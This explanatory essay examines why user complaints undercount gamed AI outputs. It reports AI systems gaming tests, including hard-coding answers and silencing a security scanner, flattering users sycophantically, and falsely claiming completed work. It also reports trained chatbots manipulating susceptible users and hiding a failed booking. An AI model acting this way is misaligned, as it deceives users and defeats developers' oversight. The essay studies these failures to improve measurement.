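Some gamed outputs fail as soon as anyone uses them. If the postage function charges $5 for every parcel outside its three tests, the owner will probably notice when the first overseas order arrives. Yang and colleagues describe a failure that a user discovered just as quickly, though they don't establish that the agent was gaming. It had rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

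Other gamed outputs are found only if someone makes the right check. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents difficult programming problems and let them read and edit the tests. An agent could therefore submit a program that opens the test file and returns the answers listed there. Such a program passes every visible test, but anyone who reads the code can see the trick, and a new test will usually expose it. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests from the agents, up to ten per problem. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden tests.

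Reading the code also worked well. GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet both classified all the programs for these problems correctly, although the dataset contained only 12 examples of reward hacking. A person or model that checks the code for gaming may therefore easily recognize a gamed program that a user would miss.

A program that works for most inputs can stay in use for months before anyone finds the fault. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions for 20.7% of the problems with clear specifications. A heuristic solution might try every possibility for small inputs and return a fixed value for large ones. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones. Gabor and colleagues don't classify heuristic solutions as reward hacking, because they may be an honest best effort. But a program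 that passes its tests without solving the problem counts as gaming under the *Countdown-Code* definition, whatever the agent intended.

In the online shop, such a program might work out how to pack each order into the fewest boxes. Its answer is right for orders of up to 20 items, but it returns "one box" for anything larger. If the shop usually sells two or three items at a time, nobody will notice until a school orders 60, perhaps half a year later.

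The user may never discover a flaw that leaves the product working. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to make the shop's code pass an automatic security scan. The agent leaves the flagged line unfixed and adds a comment that makes the scanner skip it. The scan passes and the shop takes orders as before, but a stranger who knows how to exploit that line can download every customer's address. The owner could have found the comment by reading the code, but the scan was supposed to make that unnecessary.

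Baumann and colleagues provide some evidence that users' objections are a poor guide to security flaws. They ran a security scanner on code from before and after each change in SWE-chat. Where agents had written more than 99% of the code, the changes introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the 0.15 found where people and agents had shared the writing. Yet users pushed back about as often in both groups. The scanner can raise false alarms, the projects differed, and nothing indicates that the agents were gaming.

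Some users will notice a trick that others miss. A shop that ships worldwide would discover the flat $5 charge within a day, while one that sells only to its own town might never discover it. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test an answer and are likely to have the expertise to dispute it. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who gives agents difficult, hard-to-check tasks suggests that doing so makes misbehavior both more common and more visible.

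### Do users eventually discover whatever matters?

It is often reasonable to assume that users will eventually discover any gamed output that does real damage, so low visibility mostly delays the discovery. When the postage function undercharges for heavy parcels, the courier's bills exceed the postage that customers paid. The owner can see the loss in the accounts and has an obvious place to look for the cause. If the function is wrong only for parcels that nobody sends, the owner loses nothing by never discovering the error.

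The argument depends on the error harming the user. If the function overcharges instead, the shop earns a little extra on every order at its customers' expense. A customer who objects will write to the shop, probably without knowing that an AI model wrote the code. The owner may refund the difference and never tell the company that made the model. The people whose addresses leak through the ignored security flaw are in an even worse position, because they may not learn that the leak happened, let alone where.

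A gamed output can also harm users in ways they don't trace back to it. High postage might drive away one customer in 50, but the owner sees only slightly lower sales, which could equally be due to the season or a new competitor. No particular order looks wrong, so the owner has nothing to report. Users may also notice gamed behavior but not complain because they like it.

The cause is even harder to trace when one agent hands work to another. Yang and colleagues point out that whoever continues a project tends to read the previous report instead of redoing the work, so a false claim that passes the first review may never be checked again. Suppose one agent wrongly reports that every price in the shop includes tax, and three later agents rely on that claim to prepare the invoices, the refunds and the annual accounts. An accountant who finds the discrepancy a year later will see an error in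 the accounts, and if the owner complains, they will probably blame the wrong agent.

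## What happens when gamed behavior pleases the user?

Some gamed outputs draw no complaints because users see them and like them. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an AI assistant whether to borrow $40,000 to open a second shop. The first shop barely makes a profit, so an honest answer would advise against it. An answer that praises the owner's ambition and calls the plan sound would be sycophantic, meaning it flatters or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. If the developer measures helpfulness by ratings, the flattering answer is also gamed, because it earns a good rating without helping.

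The owner can read every word of this answer and still find nothing to report. Suppose that 2% of users give an honest but discouraging answer a thumbs-down and 3% give it a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer gets 1% and 4%. If the developer counts every thumbs-down as a report of gaming, *v* · *r* · *k* is 1% for flattering answers, and the false-report rate, *f*, is 2% for honest ones. The complaint rate is then

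*c* = *p* · 1% + (1 − *p*) · 2% = 2% − *p* · 1%

It falls from 2% if the model never flatters anyone to 1% if it always does, so more gaming produces fewer complaints.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

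OpenAI then tested the model with offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Both generally looked good. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because the update had trained the model partly to earn good thumbs ratings, which OpenAI then used as evidence of quality.

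None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's expert testers didn't explicitly flag it either, but some said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the update because users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

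Meanwhile, users were complaining that the model had become obsequious, as the DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. A model can draw such complaints and still get good average ratings. Suppose the old model received 200 thumbs-downs per 1,000 ratings, all for ordinary mistakes. The new model receives only 150 because some flattered users overlook its mistakes. But 60 of those 150 come from people who dislike the flattery. The total has fallen by a quarter despite this new problem, and a developer would have to read what the 60 people wrote to discover it.

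Even if only a small minority of users complained, they were right about the model, because one reproducible example is enough to show that it flatters people. But OpenAI hasn't said how many users complained or how much their complaints contributed to the rollback. The flattery was also unusually blatant, and a milder version might have drawn too few complaints to stand out.

### How people rate sycophantic answers

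Experiments can show more directly how agreement affects ratings, because researchers control which answers agree with the user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with that person or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

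Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again for similar questions. It left them about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Many users described the sycophantic models as "objective," "fair" or "honest." Someone who mistakes flattery for an impartial opinion sees no problem to report, so sycophancy can be hard to notice even for a user who has read the whole answer.

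The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so people may have been penalizing criticism more than rewarding flattery. Nobody independent judged who was right in the live chats, so the chatbot's endorsement may sometimes have been deserved.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared ordinary GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, with three versions whose system prompts made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a benchmark in which a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong or alternative answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the ordinary one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

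They then assigned 398 people to the four versions. About half discussed policy questions with the model, and the rest asked it for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

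These results suggest that users rate a model lower when it becomes less agreeable but barely higher when it flatters them more than usual. However, each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences. The accuracy scores also come from the benchmark, not the participants' conversations, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. People may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its accuracy.

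Users' tastes also differ. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. A reward based on average ratings would favor the sycophantic AI, although almost half of these people preferred one of the other two.

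### Approval in real conversations

Anthropic's records of real conversations suggest the same thing, though they are harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential". This is the potential to lead the user to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values.

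A conversation has severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality if, for example, the model confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. This was the most common of the three severe types, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%).

The researchers also examined a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average. This was true for all three types of potential and consistent across topics, so it's not just because users rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

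Some conversations also contained signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude drafted. The share of thumbs-ups was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, partly because the researchers often identified these cases from users' expressions of regret. But users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-ups than average, and seem not to have realized that anything was wrong.

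The ratings are limited evidence because each applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that the collection probably contains too many conversations that went unusually well or badly.

The study also measured the potential for harm, not gaming. The two overlap, since sycophantic validation was the most common way the model risked distorting a user's beliefs. But in a related test, an overwhelmed user who hadn't eaten asked the model to decide what to do next. When one reply firmly told the user to stop working and eat, the researchers' automated grader counted it as supporting disempowerment. The grader passed another reply with much the same advice because that reply left the decision to the user. Someone who gives the first reply a thumbs-up may simply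 have received good help.

### Models that please only the most susceptible users

Average ratings are even less informative when a model flatters only some of its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation that training on user ratings can produce this behavior. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, to earn thumbs-ups from users simulated by another language model.

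In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rated responsible advice highly, but 2% gave high ratings to encouragement to give in. The chatbot received a short description of each user, which made those in the 2% seem gullible or dependent on it. Over several rounds of training, it learned to encourage these users while still giving the others appropriate advice. The researchers found the same effect when the descriptions didn't say outright that a user was gullible.

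A developer who relied on complaints would have seen nothing wrong, because the 98% had no reason to object and the 2% were pleased. The trained model also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behavior.

The experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit a small group of users if their ratings reward it for doing so, without anyone intending this. But the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each kind of answer, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful encouragement. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

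### When complaints become part of the reward

A developer who rewards thumbs-ups and penalizes thumbs-downs in training is using complaints to change the behavior that complaints are supposed to reveal. The training reduces the kinds of gaming that users object to and leaves the kinds that they enjoy or don't notice, so the complaint rate falls faster than gaming does.

Suppose a model games its task in two ways, each in 2,000 of every 100,000 interactions. It presents broken features as finished, and users notice a problem in 60% of these cases. It also praises bad plans, and users notice a problem in only 5% of those cases. In both cases, 5% of the users who notice a problem report it, the developer recognizes every report, and none are false. The broken features produce 60 complaints (2,000 · 0.60 · 0.05), and the unearned praise produces 5 (2,000 · 0.05 · 0.05).

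The developer now penalizes the model for complaints, and training removes 90% of the broken features. Complaints about unearned praise are too few to change that behavior. In a second scenario, the developer also rewards thumbs-ups, and unearned praise doubles.

| Per 100,000 interactions | Before training | Complaints penalized | Thumbs-ups also rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken features presented as finished | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
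| Unearned praise | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| All gamed interactions | 4,000 | 2,200 | 4,200 |
| Complaints | 65 | 11 | 16 |

When the developer only penalizes complaints, complaints fall by 83% and gaming falls by 45%. The improvement is real, but much smaller than the drop in complaints. When the developer also rewards thumbs-ups, complaints are still 75% lower than at the start, but gaming is 5% higher.

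A developer who knew the original ratio of complaints to gamed interactions would still underestimate gaming after training. An audit before training could have shown that 65 complaints corresponded to 4,000 gamed interactions. Applying that ratio to the 16 complaints in the last column gives about 985 gamed interactions, but the true number is 4,200. The ratio changed because training changed the mix of gamed behavior, and users now notice a problem in fewer than 8% of gamed interactions, down from 32.5%.

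Setting aside some users' complaints for measurement doesn't solve the problem. The model behaves the same way toward those users as toward users whose complaints were used in training, so the set-aside complaints about broken features disappear too.

In another setting, Williams and colleagues saw a chatbot replace an obvious trick with a subtler one. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, screen out conversations with harmful behavior before each round of training. The chatbot stopped claiming false successes but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

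A traveler will probably discover a missing ticket by the time they reach the airport, but someone who has decided to stay home because of the weather may never suspect that the booking tool failed. The pressure in this experiment came from an automated filter. Penalizing the AI for user complaints could have the same effect, since false confirmations would eventually draw complaints and discouraging remarks mostly wouldn't.

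### Can developers still learn from user feedback?

Ratings are still very useful to developers, even though users sometimes reward flattery. OpenAI describes its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a postage function that charges the wrong price, training on that rating pushes the model in the right direction. In the example above, penalizing only the responses that drew complaints removed 1,800 gamed interactions per 100,000.

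Ratings are safer when other rewards can outweigh them. In the example of the second shop, 4% of users gave the flattering answer a thumbs-up and 1% gave it a thumbs-down, a net score of 3 points per 100 users. The honest answer received 3% and 2%, a net score of 1 point. If a separate reward for accuracy gives the honest answer a 5-point advantage, it wins by 3 points. But if the developer triples the weight of the ratings, the flattering answer's advantage in ratings grows from 2 points to 6, and it wins by 1 point even though the accuracy reward hasn't changed. OpenAI described the same kind of shift when it explained that its changes had weakened the primary reward signal.

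A broader reward doesn't necessarily remove the problem, however. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, the kind that predicts people's ratings in RLHF, which had been trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and let the preference model choose among them. Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common when the model had more answers to choose from. The preference model therefore didn't favor such replies, as raw thumbs ratings might have, but it didn't discourage them either.

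Developers also need a measurement that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased, and they must be willing to act on it. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good.

Such tests have to resemble the situations in which the problem occurs. When Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into their therapy chatbot's training, its scores on standard tests improved, but its harmful behavior hardly decreased, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

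Asking for ratings later may also help. OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. An owner who borrowed $40,000 on a chatbot's advice might rate that advice very differently after the second shop failed. But a later rating corrects the earlier one only if the user has recognized the mistake by then. Some owners will blame the location or the economy and still think well of the chatbot because it was the only adviser that encouraged them.

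## Who reports problems, and whose experience goes uncounted?

An owner who eventually recognizes that the advice was bad, or that the postage is wrong, may or may not tell anyone. The probability that they do, *r*, differs greatly between people and channels, so developers hear a lot from some users and almost nothing from others.

Expertise affects both noticing and reporting. Professional programmers are more likely to open the code and find the three copied prices, which raises *v*. They are also more likely to know how a bug tracker works and what a useful report contains, which raises *r*. During a wave of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, the security executive Dave Kennedy warned that novice developers would not catch its flaws (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

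People have more reason to report problems when the stakes are higher or when they pay for the product. But paying customers can also cancel, as several of the power users in Nolan's article did. A cancellation doesn't count as a user report, and customers who have left no longer send complaints, so the complaint rate can fall because the most dissatisfied customers have gone.

People also need to believe that reporting will help. Some Claude Code users said publicly that they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's first responses, and a user who feels that way may not file another report.

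There is less evidence about language. A thumbs-down needs no translation, but someone who works in Japanese may have to write a bug report in English before the developer's staff or other users will act on it. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the spring complaints gathered on X, GitHub and Reddit, where English-speaking programmers are easy to find. But software development makes up about 40% of Claude.ai conversations, according to Sharma and colleagues. People who ask about their health or their marriage have no equivalent of a bug tracker where they can compare problems.

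A small group can easily supply most of the reports. Suppose a model handles a million interactions and games 2% of them, for experts and other users alike. Experts notice a problem in 60% of gamed interactions and report 20% of the problems they notice. Other users notice a problem in 20% and report 1% of those. Assume also that the developer recognizes every report and that none are false.

| | Experts | Other users |
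|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Gamed | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Noticed | 600 | 3,800 |
| Reported | 120 | 38 |

Experts account for 5% of the interactions and 76% of the complaints. If gaming doubles for everyone except the experts, gamed interactions rise by 95%, from 20,000 to 39,000, but complaints rise by only 24%, from 158 to 196. If gaming doubles for the experts alone, total gaming rises by 5% and complaints by 76%. A developer who watches only total complaints would worry far more about the second change than the first.

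### How few interactions receive feedback

The best published figure for how often people rate a model's work comes from Nam and colleagues, who found that programmers at Google rated 0.6% of turns. The roughly 200 ratings came from about 120 conversations. Even if each conversation belonged to a different person, about 250 of the 372 programmers in the study never rated anything in nine weeks.

Outsiders cannot check the 0.6% figure, which comes from Google's own records of an in-house tool. The users were also Google employees, who may feel more obliged than customers to help improve the tool, or may prefer to message the team that builds it. The figure may therefore not apply to a public chatbot.

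Larger collections of ratings don't necessarily help. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 560,000 rated Claude interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, but they set the sample at about 42,857 for each full month. Its size therefore doesn't show how many ratings users sent, and the study doesn't report a response rate.

### Do dissatisfied users dominate the ratings?

Most of Claude's sampled ratings were thumbs-ups, contrary to the common assumption that people mostly leave feedback when they are unhappy. The share was 75.7% in October 2024, 73.4% in November and 72.8% in December. It passed 80% in March 2025 and reached 83.7% that October.

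*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) describes a much smaller deployment in which ratings were also mostly positive. People building a large demonstration network used a chatbot, mostly in Japanese, and approved of 265 of the 389 responses they rated (68.1%).

Negative feedback therefore doesn't dominate every channel. But dissatisfied users could still be overrepresented in the ratings, because that depends on how many users were dissatisfied in the first place. If *s* is the share of conversations that satisfied the user, and 75% of ratings are positive, dissatisfied users are

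(25 / 75) · *s* / (1 − *s*)

times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones, assuming that people rate honestly. If 90% of conversations went well, dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate. If only 60% went well, they were half as likely. The same 75% fits both cases, and only a survey of users who didn't rate, or some other outside measure of satisfaction, could show which is closer to the truth.

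The rise from about 73% to 84% is just as hard to interpret. Claude may have improved, or become better at pleasing people. The mix of rated conversations also changed, with software development making up a shrinking share. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, fewer people send feedback about basic failures, which leaves other kinds of conversation overrepresented among the ratings.

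Bug trackers exist to collect problems, so a satisfied user has no reason to open an issue. Any difference between the share of negative messages on a tracker and the share of thumbs-downs therefore mostly reflects the different purposes of the two channels.

### One expert's logs

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, opened issue 42796 on Claude Code's public tracker. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she complained that since February Claude had been ignoring instructions, suggesting incorrect fixes and claiming to have completed work it hadn't. The issue drew more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*.

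The issue came with Claude's analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). InfoQ (2026) credits the analysis to Laurenzo, but benvanik (2026) posted it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* as Claude's work on "my extensive data", so the logs may belong to a team or to someone other than Laurenzo.

| | January 30 to February 12 | March 8 to 23 |
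|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Few users could produce a table like this. Most people who sensed a decline could say only that Claude seemed worse. An expert with months of saved logs can compare the same measures before and after a suspected decline. They can also describe a change in how the agent works, such as editing files without reading them, that someone looking at the finished code would miss. Other people can then dispute specific numbers, which they can't do with a general impression.

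Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the issue and also posted his reply to Hacker News as bcherny. The analysis had linked the decline to an update that hid the model's written reasoning. Cherny answered that the update changed only what users saw, and that saved logs would lack the reasoning even though the model had produced it. But he also confirmed two changes that could have affected how long the model reasoned. In February the model began setting its own reasoning length, and in early March Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium.

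Laurenzo was right that something had changed. Anthropic later traced the complaints to three product changes, including the lower effort setting, and InfoQ reports that Anthropic's internal tests had missed all three. None of them changed what training rewarded, so a developer who treated every false claim of completion in these logs as learned gaming could have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

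The logs also have weaknesses as a measurement. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February, then expanded to between five and more than ten, across ten projects, just as quality seemed to fall. The reported percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the early period and about 15,000 in the later one. The agent may have read fewer files per edit partly because it was doing different work.

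Some records are probably missing as well. The analysis lists 5,608 user prompts for February but only 1,498 requests to the model, even though a prompt normally requires at least one request. It reports gaps in January's logs but not in February's.

One user's script to stop Claude from quitting early or disclaiming responsibility for errors activated 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user wrote it in response to this behavior, so the earlier zero may mean only that the script wasn't running yet. The total also doesn't match its breakdowns, since the listed categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176.

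Even perfect logs from one workplace would be a poor guide to everyone else's experience. This user was writing graphics drivers and other low-level software, with agents that worked unattended for half an hour or more and an instruction file of over 5,000 words. Someone who asks for a postage function makes very different demands. Cherny defended the medium setting as the best balance for "most users", and that could have been true even if it ruined this user's work. (Anthropic later decided that the setting had been a mistake.)

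A large dataset doesn't solve this problem. Suppose only 1% of the variation in some measure comes from differences between users, and the other 99% from differences between tool calls by the same user. Even if the user had been picked at random, 234,760 tool calls from one person would estimate the average for all users about as precisely as 100 tool calls from 100 different people. More logs from the same person would hardly improve the estimate. In fact, this user came forward because the product had failed them.

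The reactions don't turn the issue into a survey either, since people can react to a post without having had the problem.

### What drug safety has measured

Medical researchers have studied missing reports for decades. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can report suspected side effects to a regulator, and researchers can compare these reports with fuller records from closely monitored patients. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that allowed this comparison.

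The median underreporting rate was 94%, so in a typical study the voluntary system received reports of only 6% of the reactions in the fuller record. The middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%. At 82%, each report represents between five and six reactions, and at 98% it represents 50.

In some settings, serious drug reactions were reported more often. In five studies of general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, however, the median was still 95% for serious reactions. The UK government gave Parliament a more encouraging estimate, recorded in Hansard (2004), that general practitioners reported 30% to 50% of serious reactions not already listed in the drug's product information. Doctors may consider reactions that are both serious and new more worth reporting.

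A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, shows that reporting can vary widely even for severe conditions. Canada's national program received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. At one Australian center, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions in a group of 81 patients. These reactions are hard to overlook, so the difference probably comes more from the people and institutions involved than from the symptoms.

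Hazell and Shakir's 6% combines noticing with reporting, like *v* · *r*. Professionals might notice 10% of reactions and report 60% of those, or notice 60% and report 10% of those. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey meant to separate the two. Of 55 health professionals who had never filed a report, 43 said they would have done so if they had ever suspected a reaction. Of the 77 who had filed at least one, only 39 said they always reported their suspicions. These answers are self-reported, but they suggest that many nonreporters never noticed anything to report, so reminding them to file reports would have little effect.

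Health care professionals' knowledge and attitudes were also strongly related to underreporting in a 2009 review, which García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues updated in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023).

The 94% figure can't be applied directly to AI. Health professionals are trained to recognize side effects, while most AI users have never heard of reward hacking, which suggests that even more gaming goes unreported. Other differences suggest the opposite; for instance, objecting to a chatbot takes only seconds.

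Drug researchers also have better records for comparison. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively monitored patients. A daily dose of an eye drop contains the same ingredients from year to year. Rates are harder to compare for AI because an interaction can be one question or an afternoon's work, and the developer can change the model or its settings at any time.

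The most important difference from drugs is that an AI model can be trained to satisfy the people who check its outputs. Further training can therefore reduce the fraction of gamed outputs that people report, even if the users and the reporting system stay the same.

### Reports that AI helps to write

AI tools have made bug reports easier to write, and some reports now begin without a user having had a problem. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, filed between January 2024 and September 2026. The projects cover many kinds of software, so the study is about bug reporting in general, not complaints about AI models.

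The share of reports with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers had to rely on what reporters disclosed and what the projects' maintainers suspected.

Of the 3,000 reports involving AI, 2,508 came from people who had found a bug themselves and used AI to diagnose it, suggest a fix or write the report. About 70% of these bugs had come up in ordinary use of the software, close to the 66% for reports with no known AI involvement. Such reports still reflect somebody's experience, and AI may have enabled people without the time, expertise or English skills to file them.

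In another 396 reports, AI found the bug. Only 14% of these came from ordinary use, and more than half came from reading source code. A count that includes them partly measures how much code people have asked AI to inspect. The number of these reports grew from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

AI also makes it harder to judge a report by how professional it looks. Half of the reports involving AI contained thorough information, compared with a third of the others, though the gap narrowed to 8.7 percentage points when Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter. Yet maintainers were no more likely to confirm the bugs in reports involving AI. Bugs were more likely to be confirmed when reporters used AI to reproduce them, but not when they used it to write the report. Maintainers rejected 24% of the test cases that reporters had labeled as AI-generated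 (8 of 34), compared with 5% of other test cases.

There is no sign in the study so far that AI tools have increased duplicate reports. They could do so, because many people can now ask a tool to turn the same popular complaint into a new report. Maintainers checked for duplicates about as often whether or not AI was involved, but that doesn't show how many duplicates there were.

Duplicate reports are hard to count. If 500 users independently encounter the same gamed test, a developer who merges their reports reduces 500 experiences to one entry, but leaving duplicates separate can make one person's story, copied by 499 others, look like 500 experiences. Usage logs can help distinguish independent reports from copied ones, since someone who only copied a complaint may have no session in which the problem occurred.

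The quality of AI-written reports can also change quickly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after a surge of poor submissions pushed the share they could confirm below 5%. By April that share had recovered to about 16%. Better AI models may explain some of the recovery, but so may the end of the payments, which had given people a reason to submit reports they hadn't checked.

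## How long after a release do complaints arrive?

Complaints about a new model can arrive within hours or take months. OpenAI concluded within two days of finishing the GPT-4o rollout that the model was misbehaving. In another case, months passed between the first sign of a model's habit of mentioning goblins and the discovery of the cause.

Complaints take time to arrive because enough users have to encounter the behavior, some of them have to notice it, and some of those have to report it. The developer then needs time to distinguish their reports from the complaints that arrive every day.

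The first part depends mostly on how many people use the product. If a model games one session in 2,000, a product with 200 sessions a day produces about one case every ten days, while one with 200,000 produces about 100 on the first day. Noticing can take much longer, as with the packing function that fails only when a school orders 60 items. Reporting may take seconds in a chat, but a user may put off a bug report until they have a free afternoon or see someone else describe the same problem.

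For a popular product, the last part can take weeks. Suppose a developer normally receives 400 complaints a day. If users complain independently of one another, the daily count typically varies by about 20, the square root of 400. Over *n* days, this random variation grows to about 20 · √*n*, while a new problem that causes *e* extra complaints a day adds *e* · *n*. If the developer investigates once the excess reaches three times the usual variation, the wait in days is

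*n* = (60 / *e*)²

With 20 extra complaints a day, the developer needs nine days. With 10, they need 36.

Sorting complaints by symptom helps if the new problem has a distinctive one. If only 16 of the usual 400 daily complaints say that the model forgot an instruction, that count varies by about 4 from day to day, and 10 extra such complaints a day stand out within two days. Sorting helps less with gaming because users may report it as an ordinary error.

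The formula also assumes that the usual level of complaints stays constant. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes from a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For pairs of models that hadn't changed, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.53 percentage points a month for English prompts and 2.38 points for Chinese ones. At the English rate, that share would rise by about 4.6 points in three months even if the developer changed nothing.

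### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, gives dates for the three changes behind that spring's complaints. All three were product faults, not gaming.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
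| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

User complaints led to both the first change and its reversal. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February with the effort set to high, some users complained that it thought so long the program seemed frozen. Anthropic switched the default to medium, which in its tests was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Soon afterward, users reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and the company eventually restored the old default. It had announced the change inside the product, so it probably spent the 34 days less on finding a cause than on deciding whether the extra speed was worth the complaints.

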